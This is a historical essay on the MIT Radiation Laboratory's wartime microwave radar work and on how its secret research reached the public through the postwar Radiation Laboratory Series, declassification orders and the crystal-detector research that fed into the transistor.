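# The MIT Radiation Laboratory and the release of wartime electronics research: does secret research in war become public progress afterwards?

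## Microwave radar, wartime secrecy and the MIT Radiation Laboratory

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was a secret microwave radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It opened in November 1940, about a year before the United States entered the Second World War, and closed on 31 December 1945. The federal government paid for the work under contract, and MIT provided the buildings and administration. Most of the early scientists were physicists on leave from other universities. At its peak the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people.

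Outsiders could read almost nothing about the laboratory's work while it was under way. Much of it became available afterwards through books, surplus equipment and the knowledge of staff who went home. The laboratory is therefore a good case for testing the common belief that secret wartime research becomes progress for everybody once the fighting stops.

### How radar works

A radar set sends out a very short burst of radio waves, called a pulse, and picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by that speed, because the pulse travels out and back. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of American wartime research, compared this to shouting at a cliff and timing the echo with a stopwatch. Radar timing has to be very precise, because light covers 328 yards in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so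 an aircraft 1,000 yards away returns an echo after about six microseconds. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, the government's 1945 report explaining the subject to the public, wartime sets could time an echo to about a thirtieth of a microsecond, which fixes the distance to within 5 or 10 yards.

Direction is harder. The antenna concentrates the pulse into a beam, much as the reflector in a flashlight does with light, and the operator notes where the antenna is pointing when the echo is strongest. A narrow beam gives a better bearing than a wide one, and a better chance of telling two aircraft from one. For a dish antenna the usual rule of thumb is:

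beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

A dish 1 metre across, working at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, produces a beam 70 × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 7 degrees wide. That is still coarse, since twenty miles out the beam is almost two and a half miles across. But most radar at the start of the war used wavelengths of about 1.5 metres or longer, and a 7-degree beam at 1.5 metres needs an antenna 70 × 1.5 ÷ 7 = 15 metres across, which a hilltop station could carry but a night fighter could not.

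Radar engineers knew well before the war that there was a strong case for microwaves, radio waves with wavelengths of roughly 1 to 30 centimetres, but they lacked a powerful enough source. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes how the US Army's Signal Corps tried microwaves anyway. In 1934 its engineers, working with the Radio Corporation of America, detected a ship half a mile away using a tube that gave about 2.5 watts at 9 centimetres. By 1936 they had concluded that no available tube was powerful enough to detect aircraft at a useful range, and they went back to longer waves.

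### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard mission

A new form of the magnetron solved the problem. Albert Hull of General Electric had invented the original tube in 1916, while looking for a way around a patent dispute over ordinary vacuum tubes. In a magnetron, electrons travel from a central cathode toward the metal anode around it, and a magnetic field bends their paths into spirals. Researchers in Czechoslovakia and Japan found in the 1920s that magnetrons could generate very short radio waves. By 1939 people in at least twelve countries had studied the device and published much of what they found.

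John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, rebuilt the anode. They drilled six cylindrical cavities into a block of copper, spaced evenly around the cathode. Each cavity resonates at a wavelength that depends on its dimensions, much as a bottle sounds a particular note when someone blows across its neck. The circling electrons feed energy into the oscillation as they pass the cavities. On 21 February 1940 the device produced about 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres.

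The Birmingham prototype was still a bench experiment, held between the poles of a laboratory electromagnet. E. C. S. Megaw and colleagues at the British General Electric Company's laboratories in Wembley turned it into a sealed tube that produced strong pulses, with a permanent magnet and a better cathode. They tested their own prototype on 29 June 1940, according to *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*, an account from the archives of the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Ciardiello notes in *The development of the British cavity magnetron* that the Birmingham prototype had six cavities and ran continuously, while the tube that went to America had eight and ran in pulses.

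A mission under Sir Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the British government, took the magnetron to the United States in September 1940. Britain was under air attack and short of industrial capacity, and the British and American governments had agreed to exchange military science. Brittain wrote that the British hesitated to share the magnetron for fear that the design would reach German intelligence, but they handed it over. At Bell Telephone Laboratories on 6 October, the tube produced 10-kilowatt pulses at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. It had about five times the power and four times the frequency of the tubes that the Americans had planned to use in a new radar.

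Sources disagree about who invented the cavity magnetron. Karl Compton, MIT's president during the war, credited "Dr. Oliphant" in his account of the laboratory's founding, which appeared in the *Index* edited by Henney (1953), the last volume of the laboratory's published series. Brittain names Boot and Randall as the inventors and Mark Oliphant as the head of their Birmingham research group. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Boot's papers, *BOOT, Henry Albert Howard* (1979), also records that Randall and Boot built the first one in the winter of 1939–40. A plaque at Birmingham adds James Sayers, another member of the group (University of Birmingham, *Milestone plaque commemorates success of microwave pioneers*). Compton seems to have named the professor in charge. The usual attribution to Randall and Boot stands, though Megaw deserves much of the credit for making the magnetron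 usable.

The central idea behind the most valuable secret in microwave radar was openly published in 1940. That year, two researchers in Leningrad described a magnetron with cavities drilled into a copper block, which produced up to 300 watts at about 10 centimetres. An American engineering journal printed an English translation in 1944, during the war. The paper did not cover pulsed operation, which most radar needs, and it apparently came too late to influence the work at Birmingham. But Randall and Boot did draw on earlier open research. Many magnetron papers appeared from 1933 until wartime rules stopped them in 1940, and the two had studied a theory of the magnetron published in 1935 by K. Posthumus, of the Philips company in the Netherlands.

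### Founding the laboratory

When the magnetron arrived, the United States had only just set up an organisation that could receive it. In June 1940 President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Its head was Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. A year later the NDRC became part of a larger civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also under Bush. OSRD reported to the president, not to the armed services, and contracted with universities and companies to do the research.

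Compton headed the NDRC division that covered detection. He assigned the subject to Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer who ran a private physics laboratory and had already begun working on microwaves. The two men toured the Army and Navy radar sites that year. Compton recalled that the commanding officer at the Signal Corps laboratories became much more welcoming when he learned that the visitors might have money. Loomis's committee chose microwaves partly because the services were busy with longer waves. In the autumn, after talks with the British, it made a 10-centimetre radar for night fighters its first project.

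MIT was the third choice of site. The Carnegie Institution's laboratory had too little room, and the Army withdrew its offer of a hangar at Bolling Field in Washington just before the committee was due to approve it. Compton telephoned MIT to ask for 11,000 square feet and the use of a hangar at the Boston airport, and got an answer within hours. About 15 physicists met at MIT on 10 November 1940. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, had helped to pick them, mostly from people who built cyclotrons, because those machines, like radar, need large amounts of high-frequency power. The physicist Lee DuBridge became director. He wrote in his essay for Henney's volume that most of the first group had never heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio.

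The laboratory's scientists learned quickly. They had a crude radar set working on an MIT roof by mid-January 1941 and another flying in an Army bomber in March. Congress would not vote the next year's funds until the end of June, but the universities that had lent the scientists wanted to know by spring whether they were coming back. So MIT guaranteed half a million dollars of salaries, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed another half million.

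### Size, output and the place of research

The Radiation Laboratory had more than 400 staff by the time of Pearl Harbor in December 1941. At the end of the war it had just under 4,000, with half a million square feet of space and field stations around the world. MIT's contracts with OSRD came to $106.8 million, 23 percent of the agency's research spending, and nearly all of the contract money went to the laboratory.

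The equipment cost far more than the laboratory. By DuBridge's count, the staff worked on some 100 models of radar, and manufacturers had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated there, with another $1 billion on order when the war ended. The Joint Board valued all the radar delivered to the American services by July 1945 at about $2.7 billion. If the two figures cover the same kinds of goods, roughly half of American radar by value originated at the laboratory. The laboratory's models included sets for finding submarines, bombing through cloud and aiming anti-aircraft guns. Its one large project outside microwaves was Loran, a long-range radio navigation system for ships and aircraft.

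These sums are a poor measure of scientific progress. Although people often called the place a research laboratory, DuBridge wrote, research in the strict sense was only a "small, though vital" share of its work. He listed eleven functions, of which research on microwave equipment and techniques was one. The other ten ran from component engineering and system design, through help for manufacturers, field trials and crew training, to building small batches of sets by hand for immediate use in combat. As more equipment reached the field, the later items on the list took up more of the effort, and it was "always a struggle" to protect long-range work from the pressure to ship. Isidor Rabi, who led the research groups, had a partial remedy in a sister laboratory at Columbia University, which OSRD's radar organisation deliberately kept away from equipment problems. The Columbia laboratory did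 much of the work at wavelengths near 1 centimetre.

Much of the laboratory's work was the development of parts, which fell between pure research and building finished radar sets. DuBridge wrote that parts for microwave radar "simply did not exist in 1940". The laboratory's two largest divisions worked on magnetrons, antennas, receivers, crystal detectors and circuits that kept time to a microsecond. By the spring of 1941 the laboratory and the Raytheon company had a magnetron running at 3 centimetres, which by the rule of thumb above narrows the beam of a 1-metre dish from 7 degrees to about 2. The work on parts had the best prospects outside the military, because a good microwave receiver or timing circuit was as useful to a physicist as to a gunner, while a radar for a particular bomber had little use after the war.

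### Secret from whom?

Secrecy was severe at first. During manoeuvres in New York State in 1940, the Army kept even its own generals away from the radar unless they had a direct part in its operation. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described five years of work behind "tight military security" and also called it one of the most extraordinary cooperative efforts in the history of science. Both descriptions are fair, because the very large group of people working under this secrecy exchanged results freely among themselves.

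This group, the cleared community, consisted of the laboratories, companies and allied governments permitted to share classified results. It included the main British radar establishment, the Army and Navy laboratories, Bell Laboratories, General Electric, Westinghouse and, as production grew, hundreds of manufacturers. Scientists also came from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 1941 the laboratory sent one of its night-fighter radar sets to England for trials against a British one. The American transmitter was more powerful, the British receiver was better, and engineers combined the best parts of each into a set that outperformed both. In 1943 the laboratory opened a branch at Malvern, next door to the British establishment.

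Not all wartime secrets were handled this way. On paper, the NDRC followed Army and Navy rules that called for strict compartmentalization, under which each person learns only what the job requires. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by Wellerstein, showed that General Leslie Groves pressed hard for compartmentalization at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was being developed, while most of the scientists wanted free exchange. The radar groups were less strict in practice. DuBridge thought the close contact between groups had multiplied the laboratory's effectiveness. As its director, he was likely to think well of it, but the trials in England support his view.

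Secrecy kept only part of the story of radar from the general public. Late in the war, Time's *The Word*, a short magazine item, called radar one of the worst-kept secrets of the war and blamed the official silence mainly on a quarrel between American and British inventors over patents. Time gave little evidence for the quarrel. If the story is right, part of the secrecy no longer served a military purpose by then. But the public had learned only that radar existed and that it worked by echoes, which would not help anyone build a 3-centimetre receiver.

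### Banked progress

*Banked progress* here means knowledge that people produce in secret, preserve in usable form and release later so that outsiders can build on it. How much of it a war leaves behind depends on three things.

Secret research's contribution to public progress depends partly on how much it adds beyond what open research would have found in the same years, which is hard to establish. The Leningrad paper suggests that some version of the cavity magnetron would have reached the public without any war. Peacetime companies and universities are much less likely to have paid thousands of people to develop every part of a microwave system at once. Spending doesn't show how much the secret research added, because so much of the money bought hardware, training and repairs.

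How much secret research adds to public progress also depends on how much of it is released in a form that others can use. A radar set without an explanation adds only a little. The Radiation Laboratory could not simply have stayed open and let its knowledge spread gradually, because universities did not want secret work on campus in peacetime. Most such projects ended quickly after the war for that reason, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). What the staff knew had to leave with them or be written down, and much of it went into the 27 technical volumes and index of the Radiation Laboratory Series.

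However, while results stay secret, someone outside the cleared community may repeat work that is already done, or never make the follow-on invention that a published result would have prompted. Inventors can also lose directly, as when the Patent Office forbade applicants to disclose their own inventions. Mostly the loss goes unseen, because nobody keeps a record of the papers that people did not write. The magnetron gives some idea of what can be lost. Posthumus worked for a Dutch company that wanted a radio link, and published the theory in an ordinary engineering journal. Five years later two physicists in Birmingham, who had no time to read the whole literature, had that theory to work from.

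## How the laboratory's secret work became 28 public books

Isidor Rabi, by then the laboratory's associate director, proposed the books in the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe looked nearly over. He thought that basic science had stalled during the war, but that five years of radar work had produced about twenty years' worth of ordinary progress in antennas, microwave circuits, crystals and the behaviour of radio waves in the atmosphere. Nobody can check this estimate, and Rabi had led much of the research himself.

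He also worried that if the MIT staff scattered without writing anything down, only Bell Telephone Laboratories would hold the knowledge. Bell had contributed heavily to microwave radar and, unlike the Radiation Laboratory, would still exist after the war. This worry appears in later histories of radar, but Louis Ridenour, the physicist who edited the Series, did not mention it in his account of how the Series was made, written for Henney's *Index*. Taken literally, the worry was exaggerated, because the British and other American companies in the cleared community held much of the same knowledge, but none of the companies had a duty to publish what it knew.

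### A slow start

The first outlines for the books covered only the basic theory and techniques of microwaves. Planning stopped when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes in December 1944. Some of the staff had accused Rabi of wasting effort on books during the war, and he went to Los Alamos for a while to escape the criticism.

Some later accounts date the start of work on the books to late 1944, under Ridenour, but he wrote that he became editor-in-chief in May 1945 and that "actual work" began about 1 June. Both dates could be right if the earlier one refers to the planning. Later accounts also say that most manuscripts were complete when the laboratory closed on 31 December 1945. Ridenour, however, described the writing at that point as only well under way, and DuBridge thought that the staff finished most of it in the six to nine months after their other projects ended. Ridenour and DuBridge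 were in charge, so they are more likely to be right. OSRD would also have had little reason to set aside half a million dollars for 1946 if the books had been nearly done.

Progress was slow in the summer of 1945 because most of the scientists cared more about finishing their equipment than describing it. Opposition disappeared when Japan surrendered in August, and about 250 of the staff eventually stayed on as authors and editors. Ridenour's office also expanded Rabi's original plan, adding books on whole systems, such as radar beacons and Loran, and on specialised subjects, such as mechanical computing linkages.

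### Contract, money and labour

Ridenour found the publishing contract harder to organise than the writing, "mainly because no pattern existed for what was being attempted". The laboratory had worked for a federal agency, so the Government Printing Office had to approve any arrangement. It decided that a commercial publisher would be quicker. Three firms made proposals, and McGraw-Hill's was the most favourable to the government.

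The contract needed an author, and only MIT, as the laboratory's contractor, could sign as one. MIT therefore had to promise manuscripts from hundreds of people who would soon leave for other jobs and whom it could not force to finish. Ridenour wrote that the negotiations could easily have collapsed at this point. James Killian, MIT's vice-president, and Curtis Benjamin of McGraw-Hill kept them going, and the parties signed on 14 November 1945, less than seven weeks before the laboratory closed.

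Until then the laboratory's own budget had covered the writing. OSRD set aside $500,000 for the first half of 1946, which let Ridenour's group, the Office of Publications, continue after the laboratory closed. Later accounts give the final cost as $495,024. Either figure is less than half of one percent of the $106.8 million that MIT received in OSRD contracts.

The sum still paid for a large production office. Ridenour estimated that it would need about 75 typists at the peak, 100 draftsmen to draw the figures, and a ton and a half of copy paper, and he later called these estimates surprisingly accurate. The office ran its own photographic service. It also wrote a style manual, because no suitable one for technical books existed, and McGraw-Hill lent it an editor to help keep the notation consistent across volumes.

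Authors were harder to find than typists. Those who stayed often postponed or gave up fellowships, professorships or jobs in industry. When the office closed in 1946, many still had proofs to correct and some had chapters to write. They did this work unpaid, in their spare time. The jackets of the 27 technical volumes carry 53 names, though hundreds of people contributed.

The books drew on far more than the laboratory's own results. Engineers from the main manufacturers and liaison officers from the services already worked on the site, so the editors had access to other American groups' work. B. V. Bowden, a British physicist, joined the editorial staff to find British documents and make sure that nobody overlooked important British work. *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (Knight, 2013) lists Bowden as an author of at least two chapters of the first volume. Bell Laboratories, which Rabi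 supposedly feared would keep the subject to itself, had its staff read manuscripts before publication and point out mistakes and gaps.

The financial terms followed from the public having already paid for the work. McGraw-Hill paid for typesetting, printing and binding, and the usual author's royalties went to the United States Treasury. The publisher could hold the copyright on each volume for only ten years from publication, after which anyone could reprint it. OSRD generally allowed copyright for no longer than a publisher reasonably needed to bring out a first edition. The limit had some practical effect. Dover Publications reissued the seventh volume, Hamilton, Knipp and Kuper's *Klystrons and microwave triodes* (1948), in 1966, eight years after McGraw-Hill's rights ran out.

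### Who lifted the secrecy

While the office was choosing its first authors, the government was setting up a general procedure for releasing wartime science. On 8 June 1945, with the war against Japan still going on, President Truman signed an order covering classified scientific and technical information that any federal agency had produced or paid for. The order, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9568*, aimed for this information to be "of maximum benefit to the public", so far as security allowed.

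The order told the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, who was in charge of returning the economy to peacetime work, to review the information. Two days later, the New York Times (1945) identified him as Fred Vinson. He would first discuss a proposed release with the agency that had classified the material. If the agency objected, he could still recommend release to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, whose decision was final. A new Publication Board advised him. Its members were Vinson himself, the Attorney General and the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor, while the armed services and OSRD could send only liaison officers.

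Two other provisions mattered for radar. The president could close a whole field to review, though the order named none. The director could also negotiate similar rules with allied governments that had exchanged secrets with the United States. Without such an agreement, either the United States or Britain could have released the other's secrets by publishing its own radar work. On 25 August, after Japan's surrender, Truman's (1945) *Executive Order 9604* extended the procedure to scientific and industrial information taken from the enemy. It again left the final decision to the two secretaries.

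Neither order declassified anything by itself. Ridenour referred to an "extensive declassification of technical material at the end of 1945", but he did not mention the Publication Board or say that an order was behind the declassification. The officers who cleared his manuscripts came from the Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces. Most likely, the services made the decisions on radar themselves, and Truman's orders gave them a presidential policy in favour of release and a civilian official to answer to.

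The general public got its information first. The services, OSRD and the government's aeronautics committee had set up the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. Time reported that the board was instructed to prepare reports on radar and other wartime discoveries and to warn the British of release dates. The catalogue lists its radar report (Scientific Research and Development Office, 1945) at 53 pages and 15 cents. After the Army relaxed security, the Radiation Laboratory also announced results to the press. Time's item on peacetime radar described a radar picture of Manhattan taken through heavy cloud, showing the piers and individual buildings, and a set that could detect rain clouds for pilots to avoid.

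Engineers could also read about wartime microwave work in magazines before the books came out. The December 1945 issue of Electronics (1945), a trade magazine that McGraw-Hill also published, described a microwave radar for coastal guns in detail. In March 1946 Radio-Electronic Engineering (1946) carried articles on microwave techniques and on the cavity magnetron. Albert Hill, who wrote the article on microwave techniques, also served on the editorial staff of the klystron volume. Readers could learn from such articles how a set or a tube worked within months of the war's end, but the articles could not replace several hundred pages on how to design one.

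### Clearing the manuscripts

Despite general declassification, every volume needed its own security clearance, and a joint committee of the three services was appointed for this purpose. The editors went through each outline with the committee before the writing had gone far. They either removed doubtful entries or agreed to interpret them as covering only unclassified material. The committee later checked each manuscript to see that the author had kept to the agreement.

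Reviewing the outlines first saved a lot of work, because an author could delete a closed subject from an outline instead of discarding a finished chapter and perhaps rewriting others that depended on it. Ridenour reported that clearance, "usually troublesome", went through with a minimum of difficulty, though he was probably being polite to some degree, since he thanked the officers by name in the same passage. He did not say which entries they had removed, and a subject dropped from an outline leaves no visible gap in a finished book, so the ease of clearance is little evidence of how much the officers withheld.

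A separate review dealt with patents. The government held rights in many wartime inventions, and a careless sentence about who had invented something, or when, could weaken its case. Electronics (1946) counted more than 6,000 microwave patent applications filed during the war, few of which the Patent Office had granted. Captain R. A. Lavender, OSRD's chief patent adviser, helped set up the review, and John Batchelor read most of the manuscripts. Much of the formal clearance came after the Office of Publications had closed, so OSRD's remaining staff in Cambridge and Washington had to finish it.

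### From wartime result to printed page

In his foreword to the volumes, DuBridge wrote that it was most important to publish the material "as soon as security permitted". Kent Lundberg reproduces the foreword on a page at MIT. The table matches some wartime results with the volumes that covered their subjects, and its publication years come from Lundberg's list.

| Wartime result | Date | Volume on the subject | Published | Gap |
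|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity magnetron works at Birmingham | February 1940 | 6, *Microwave Magnetrons* | 1948 | 8 years |
| Crude microwave radar works on an MIT roof | January 1941 | 1, *Radar System Engineering* | 1947 | 6 years |
| Magnetron works at 3 centimetres | Spring 1941 | 6, *Microwave Magnetrons* | 1948 | 7 years |
| Loran project under way | Spring 1941 | 4, *Loran* | 1948 | 7 years |
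| Trials in England show the British receiver to be better | June 1941 | 23, *Microwave Receivers* | 1948 | 7 years |

Secrecy accounts for four to six years of each gap. Writing, clearing and printing took the rest, usually one to three years. The delay was shorter for results from late in the war, but the full treatment of a 1945 receiver still did not appear until 1948.

Five of the technical volumes appeared in 1947 and 15 in 1948, so 20 of the 27 were in print three years after the laboratory closed. Four followed in 1949, one in 1950 and the last two in 1951, more than five years after the general declassification. The series was also slightly smaller than planned, since an announcement in May 1946 had promised 29 titles and an index.

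Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951) marked the completion of the technical volumes on 22 March 1951. The volumes came to more than 16,000 pages, or about 600 each. McGraw-Hill had sold over 150,000 copies, an average of about 5,600 per volume. OSRD had bought about 400 copies of each, including 125 that went to the Library of Congress for exchange with other countries, so other buyers accounted for at least nine-tenths of the sales. That is a large readership for specialist books on subjects such as pulse generators.

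The books were good value, though not cheap. Eight of the volumes published in 1948 cost between $6 and $9, and at their average price a complete set would have cost a little over $200. The volume on transmission circuits cost $8.50 for 725 pages. A shorter commercial book on the same subject, also from McGraw-Hill, cost more per page, at $4 for 248 pages.

By the spring of 1951 McGraw-Hill had paid over $80,000 in royalties to the Treasury, and by January 1953 the total was $132,367. Royalties were unlikely to repay the full $500,000 direct cost of preparing the manuscripts, though Ridenour thought it possible. The government had recovered about a quarter of that sum and was receiving roughly $30,000 a year. At that rate, full repayment would have taken until about 1965, but most of the copyrights ended in 1957 or 1958. McGraw-Hill estimated that the commercial arrangement had saved the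 government a net $260,000 compared with issuing the same material as official technical reports. The firm benefited from the arrangement, but a saving is plausible because it had paid for the printing.

### How readers received the books

Rabi called the Series "the biggest thing since the Septuagint", the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, which by tradition was also the work of a large committee. John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories reviewed four volumes in Physics Today in June 1948. His judgement is more useful because he had followed microwave work with a security clearance and could tell what was new in print.

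Pierce called the books "mines of information both theoretical and empirical", of a standard rarely found in works on similar subjects. The volume on klystrons, another kind of microwave tube, included experimental and theoretical material unavailable elsewhere. It also contained the first printed statement of a problem about streams of electrons moving at several speeds at once. He was surprised by the volume on duplexers, the switches that let a radar send and receive through one antenna. Its subject was narrow, but it contained much of general interest on resonators and on waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves.

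He also thought the books' organisation suffered because many authors had written "with a deadline (not met) and as an assigned task". He found too little connection with earlier work, and proper references were sometimes missing. In one place, the name of one of the authors, Knipp, appeared instead of the technical term "Kipp point". He added that the books, despite their bulk, could not be complete or entirely up to date.

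Over the next few months Pierce reviewed four more of the books. In August he called the volume on magnetrons the authoritative work on the subject and valuable to anyone working on other microwave tubes. He recommended parts of *Electronic Instruments* to all physicists who were unsure which circuits to put into their "indispensable black boxes", though he noted that it covered nonlinear theory in five pages. In *Books* that September, he pointed out a basic error in the first chapter of the volume on transmission circuits. He wrote that it "just is not so" that the electric and magnetic fields are at right angles in every electromagnetic wave.

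The reviews are good evidence that the release put new knowledge into print. Even Pierce, whose company had shared in the wartime research, found things in the books that he could not have got elsewhere. The reviews also suggest which parts would be most widely used outside radar. Pierce thought readers would reuse the switches, pulse transformers and pulse-shaping circuits in the book on pulse generators more than its designs for complete radar pulsers. The reviews cannot show how much an outsider with no wartime experience learned from the books.

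Chris Bissell, a historian of control engineering at the Open University, saw the Series as both a technical record and "a political statement" about the role the United States meant to play after the war. In a passage that Lundberg quotes, he described that role as intellectual leader of science and technology as well as economic and political superpower.

Bissell's reading of the Series as a display of national power has some support. Vannevar Bush opened his foreword to the last volume with the ancient habit of boasting about victories in war, from Egyptian tombs to Julius Caesar, and presented the Series as a new kind of record for a war that technology had decided. The government also paid for the copies that went to foreign libraries through international exchange. But Ridenour took care to credit the British. He wrote that the idea of the laboratory had come from their magnetron, and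 he had put a British physicist on his staff to make sure their work was properly recognized. Bush also wrote that the record was meant to strengthen current military research and stop people from repeating old failures. Nothing in Ridenour's account suggests that anyone planned the books to display national power. Bissell's reading is more convincing as a description of how 27 thick American volumes must have looked to a reader in London or Moscow in 1950.

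*Textbooks and subtexts* (Bissell, 1996) also argues that textbooks written after a scientific revolution tend to hide it, because they present as settled and coherent what people had recently argued about. The paper is about control engineering, which has its own volume in the Series. The missing references that Pierce complained of had a similar effect on microwaves, as did the final index. Its compiler, Keith Henney, removed all authors' names, most names of companies and laboratories, and many entries that he thought time had made unimportant. Half a century later, Lundberg complained that nobody could use the index to look up "Nyquist", the Bell Laboratories engineer whose work on feedback appears throughout the control volume. Readers could learn from the books how to build a receiver, but it was much harder to find out who had worked out the design or what they had tried first.

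### Why these books appeared and other records did not

The Series was publicly funded, and most of its authors were still in Cambridge when the writing began. The government had also paid for the research, so no company could withhold the results to protect its business. The officers in charge of secrecy were willing to release most of the material. Other records from the same years lacked at least one of these advantages, and what happened to them helps show how much each one mattered.

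The index is the mildest case. Leon Linford, who had set the technical standards for the volumes, was supposed to prepare it while the Office of Publications was still running. But the last few manuscripts arrived late, and by then he was too busy with his own professional work. Henney, who worked for the publisher, took over the job, and the index appeared in 1953, two years after the last technical volume. Since one man's other work could delay an index this much, a plan to have hundreds of scattered scientists write 27 volumes from their new jobs would probably have failed, so the six paid months in 1946 were worth much more than they cost.

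Henry Guerlac's history of the laboratory was finished but, as DuBridge wrote in 1953, there was no means of publishing it. According to The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development*, inventors' fears for their patents had stopped its publication.

The laboratory's original reports had no publisher to edit, print and sell them, so a report could be declassified, and legally public, yet available to few people. The government catalogue for 1945 lists one 79-page report, dated 27 June 1945, under the Scientific Research and Development Office as "no longer restricted". According to the entry, the documents office had received it late and had no copies available. Two years later, *OSRD Reports* (Lowry, 1947) indexed the agency's declassified reports, so a persistent reader could at least find out what existed.

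Some records had still not been cleared for public release. OSRD had also written summary technical reports on its whole programme, and in 1953 Bush noted that these were available "through official channels to authorized persons". The Library of Congress received between 35,000 and 40,000 of the agency's reports only in 1960, when the collection was declassified, according to the library's *Technical Reports and Standards*.

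## Crystal detectors for radar and the invention of the transistor

The crystal detector in a microwave radar was a small chip of silicon or germanium with a fine wire pressed against it. In December 1947, two years after the Radiation Laboratory closed, physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories made the first transistor from a kind of germanium developed for radar. The secret wartime research contributed to the transistor, but the published Series contributed little or nothing because its volume on crystals came out too late.

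### Why radar needed crystals

An echo from a 10-centimetre radar oscillates at 3,000 megahertz (MHz), or 3,000 million times a second, which was too fast for ordinary amplifiers in 1940. The receiver therefore had to lower the frequency first, by combining the echo with a steady signal from a small oscillator inside the set. This works only in a component whose current is not simply proportional to the voltage across it. Torrey and Whitmer (1948), in *Crystal Rectifiers*, volume 15 of the Series, described such a component by adding a term in the square of the voltage. If the echo is E cos pt and the local signal is L cos qt, squaring their sum produces, among other terms:

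2EL cos pt cos qt = EL cos (p − q)t + EL cos (p + q)t

If the echo is at 3,000 MHz and the local signal is at 3,030 MHz, the new frequencies are 30 MHz and 6,030 MHz. The receiver keeps the 30 MHz signal, which ordinary tubes can amplify. Its strength is proportional to E, so it rises and falls with the echo. Engineers call this process mixing.

Vacuum tubes were good mixers at lower frequencies but poor ones at 3,000 MHz. Scaff and Ohl (1947) gave two reasons in *Development of Silicon Crystal Rectifiers for Microwave Radar Receivers*, their account of Bell's work. The metal parts inside a tube act as a capacitor, which is a serious handicap at such high frequencies, and electrons take time to cross the gap between those parts. At 3,000 MHz a cycle lasts a third of a billionth of a second, so the voltage can reverse before an electron arrives.

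The best mixer tubes also added noise, random fluctuations that hid weak echoes. Noise does the most harm at the mixer, where the echo is weakest, because later stages amplify the echo and the noise together. The Radiation Laboratory built tubes that amplified 3,000 MHz signals directly, and the best of them performed about as well as crystal receivers. But the tubes were hard to make, and nobody mass-produced them.

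Early radio listeners used crystals as detectors. They touched a wire, the "cat whisker", to a piece of mineral and hunted for a spot that acted as a rectifier, letting current flow much more easily one way than the other. Vacuum tubes had replaced crystals in radio sets by about 1925. When G. C. Southworth of Bell Laboratories needed a microwave detector in the 1930s, he went to the second-hand radio market on Cortlandt Street in New York and found some old silicon crystals, as Pearson and Brattain recalled in *History of Semiconductor Research*.

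Crystals handle high frequencies well because the contact is small. Pearson and Brattain explained that the resistance the current meets as it spreads out from the point is inversely proportional to the contact's radius, while the capacitance is proportional to the radius squared. The product of the two sets the frequency limit and is proportional to the radius, so halving the radius doubles the highest usable frequency. According to a Radiation Laboratory report, *Theory of High Frequency Rectification by Silicon Crystals*, a 10-centimetre radar needed a contact less than 0.0015 centimetres in radius. However, a smaller contact burns out more easily when part of the radar's outgoing pulse leaks into the receiver, so every design was a compromise.

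### Purifying and doping silicon

Early wartime crystals were unreliable. Frederick Seitz, who led the silicon research at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* (1995) that a radar operator would often carry several and swap them until one worked. He blamed much of the trouble on the silicon, a crude grade that steelmakers added to molten steel. The first British mixer crystals used commercial silicon about 98 percent pure, and they varied considerably from lot to lot.

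Small impurities change how silicon and germanium conduct. Each atom has four outer electrons and uses all of them in bonds with its neighbours, so a perfect crystal at absolute zero has none free to carry current. John Bardeen, one of the transistor's inventors, explained the effect of impurities in his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* (1956). An arsenic atom has five outer electrons, so one is left over and can move through the crystal, which makes the material n-type. A gallium atom has only three, which leaves a gap, or hole, that moves through the crystal like a positive charge and makes the material p-type.

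Adding impurities on purpose is called doping. One atom of antimony in ten million greatly changes how well germanium conducts, so chemists had to remove the accidental impurities before they could control a crystal by doping it.

Seitz was already advising the Du Pont company on white paint pigments, and its chemists took on silicon as a parallel project. They reacted silicon tetrachloride vapour with zinc and got silicon with only about one part in 100,000 of the impurities that mattered. Researchers then found that boron was an unusually good dopant, even at 0.001 percent. Seitz credited this discovery to his own group, while Torrey and Whitmer cited a Bell Laboratories report of November 1943. Both groups may have found it, but the Bell report is the only dated evidence.

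Laboratories in Britain and the United States also learned to treat the surface of the silicon. They heated it until an oxide film formed and drew impurities out of the layer below, then dissolved the film in acid. This left a thin surface layer that rectifies well but conducts poorly, on top of a body that conducts well and wastes little power.

Scaff and Ohl reported that the crystals' ratio of forward to reverse current at one volt improved about fiftyfold in four years. By late 1944 Western Electric, which manufactured Bell's designs, was making more than 50,000 crystals a month. But Torrey and Whitmer wrote that nobody yet understood why some dopants worked better than others, and that making good crystals was "still something of an art".

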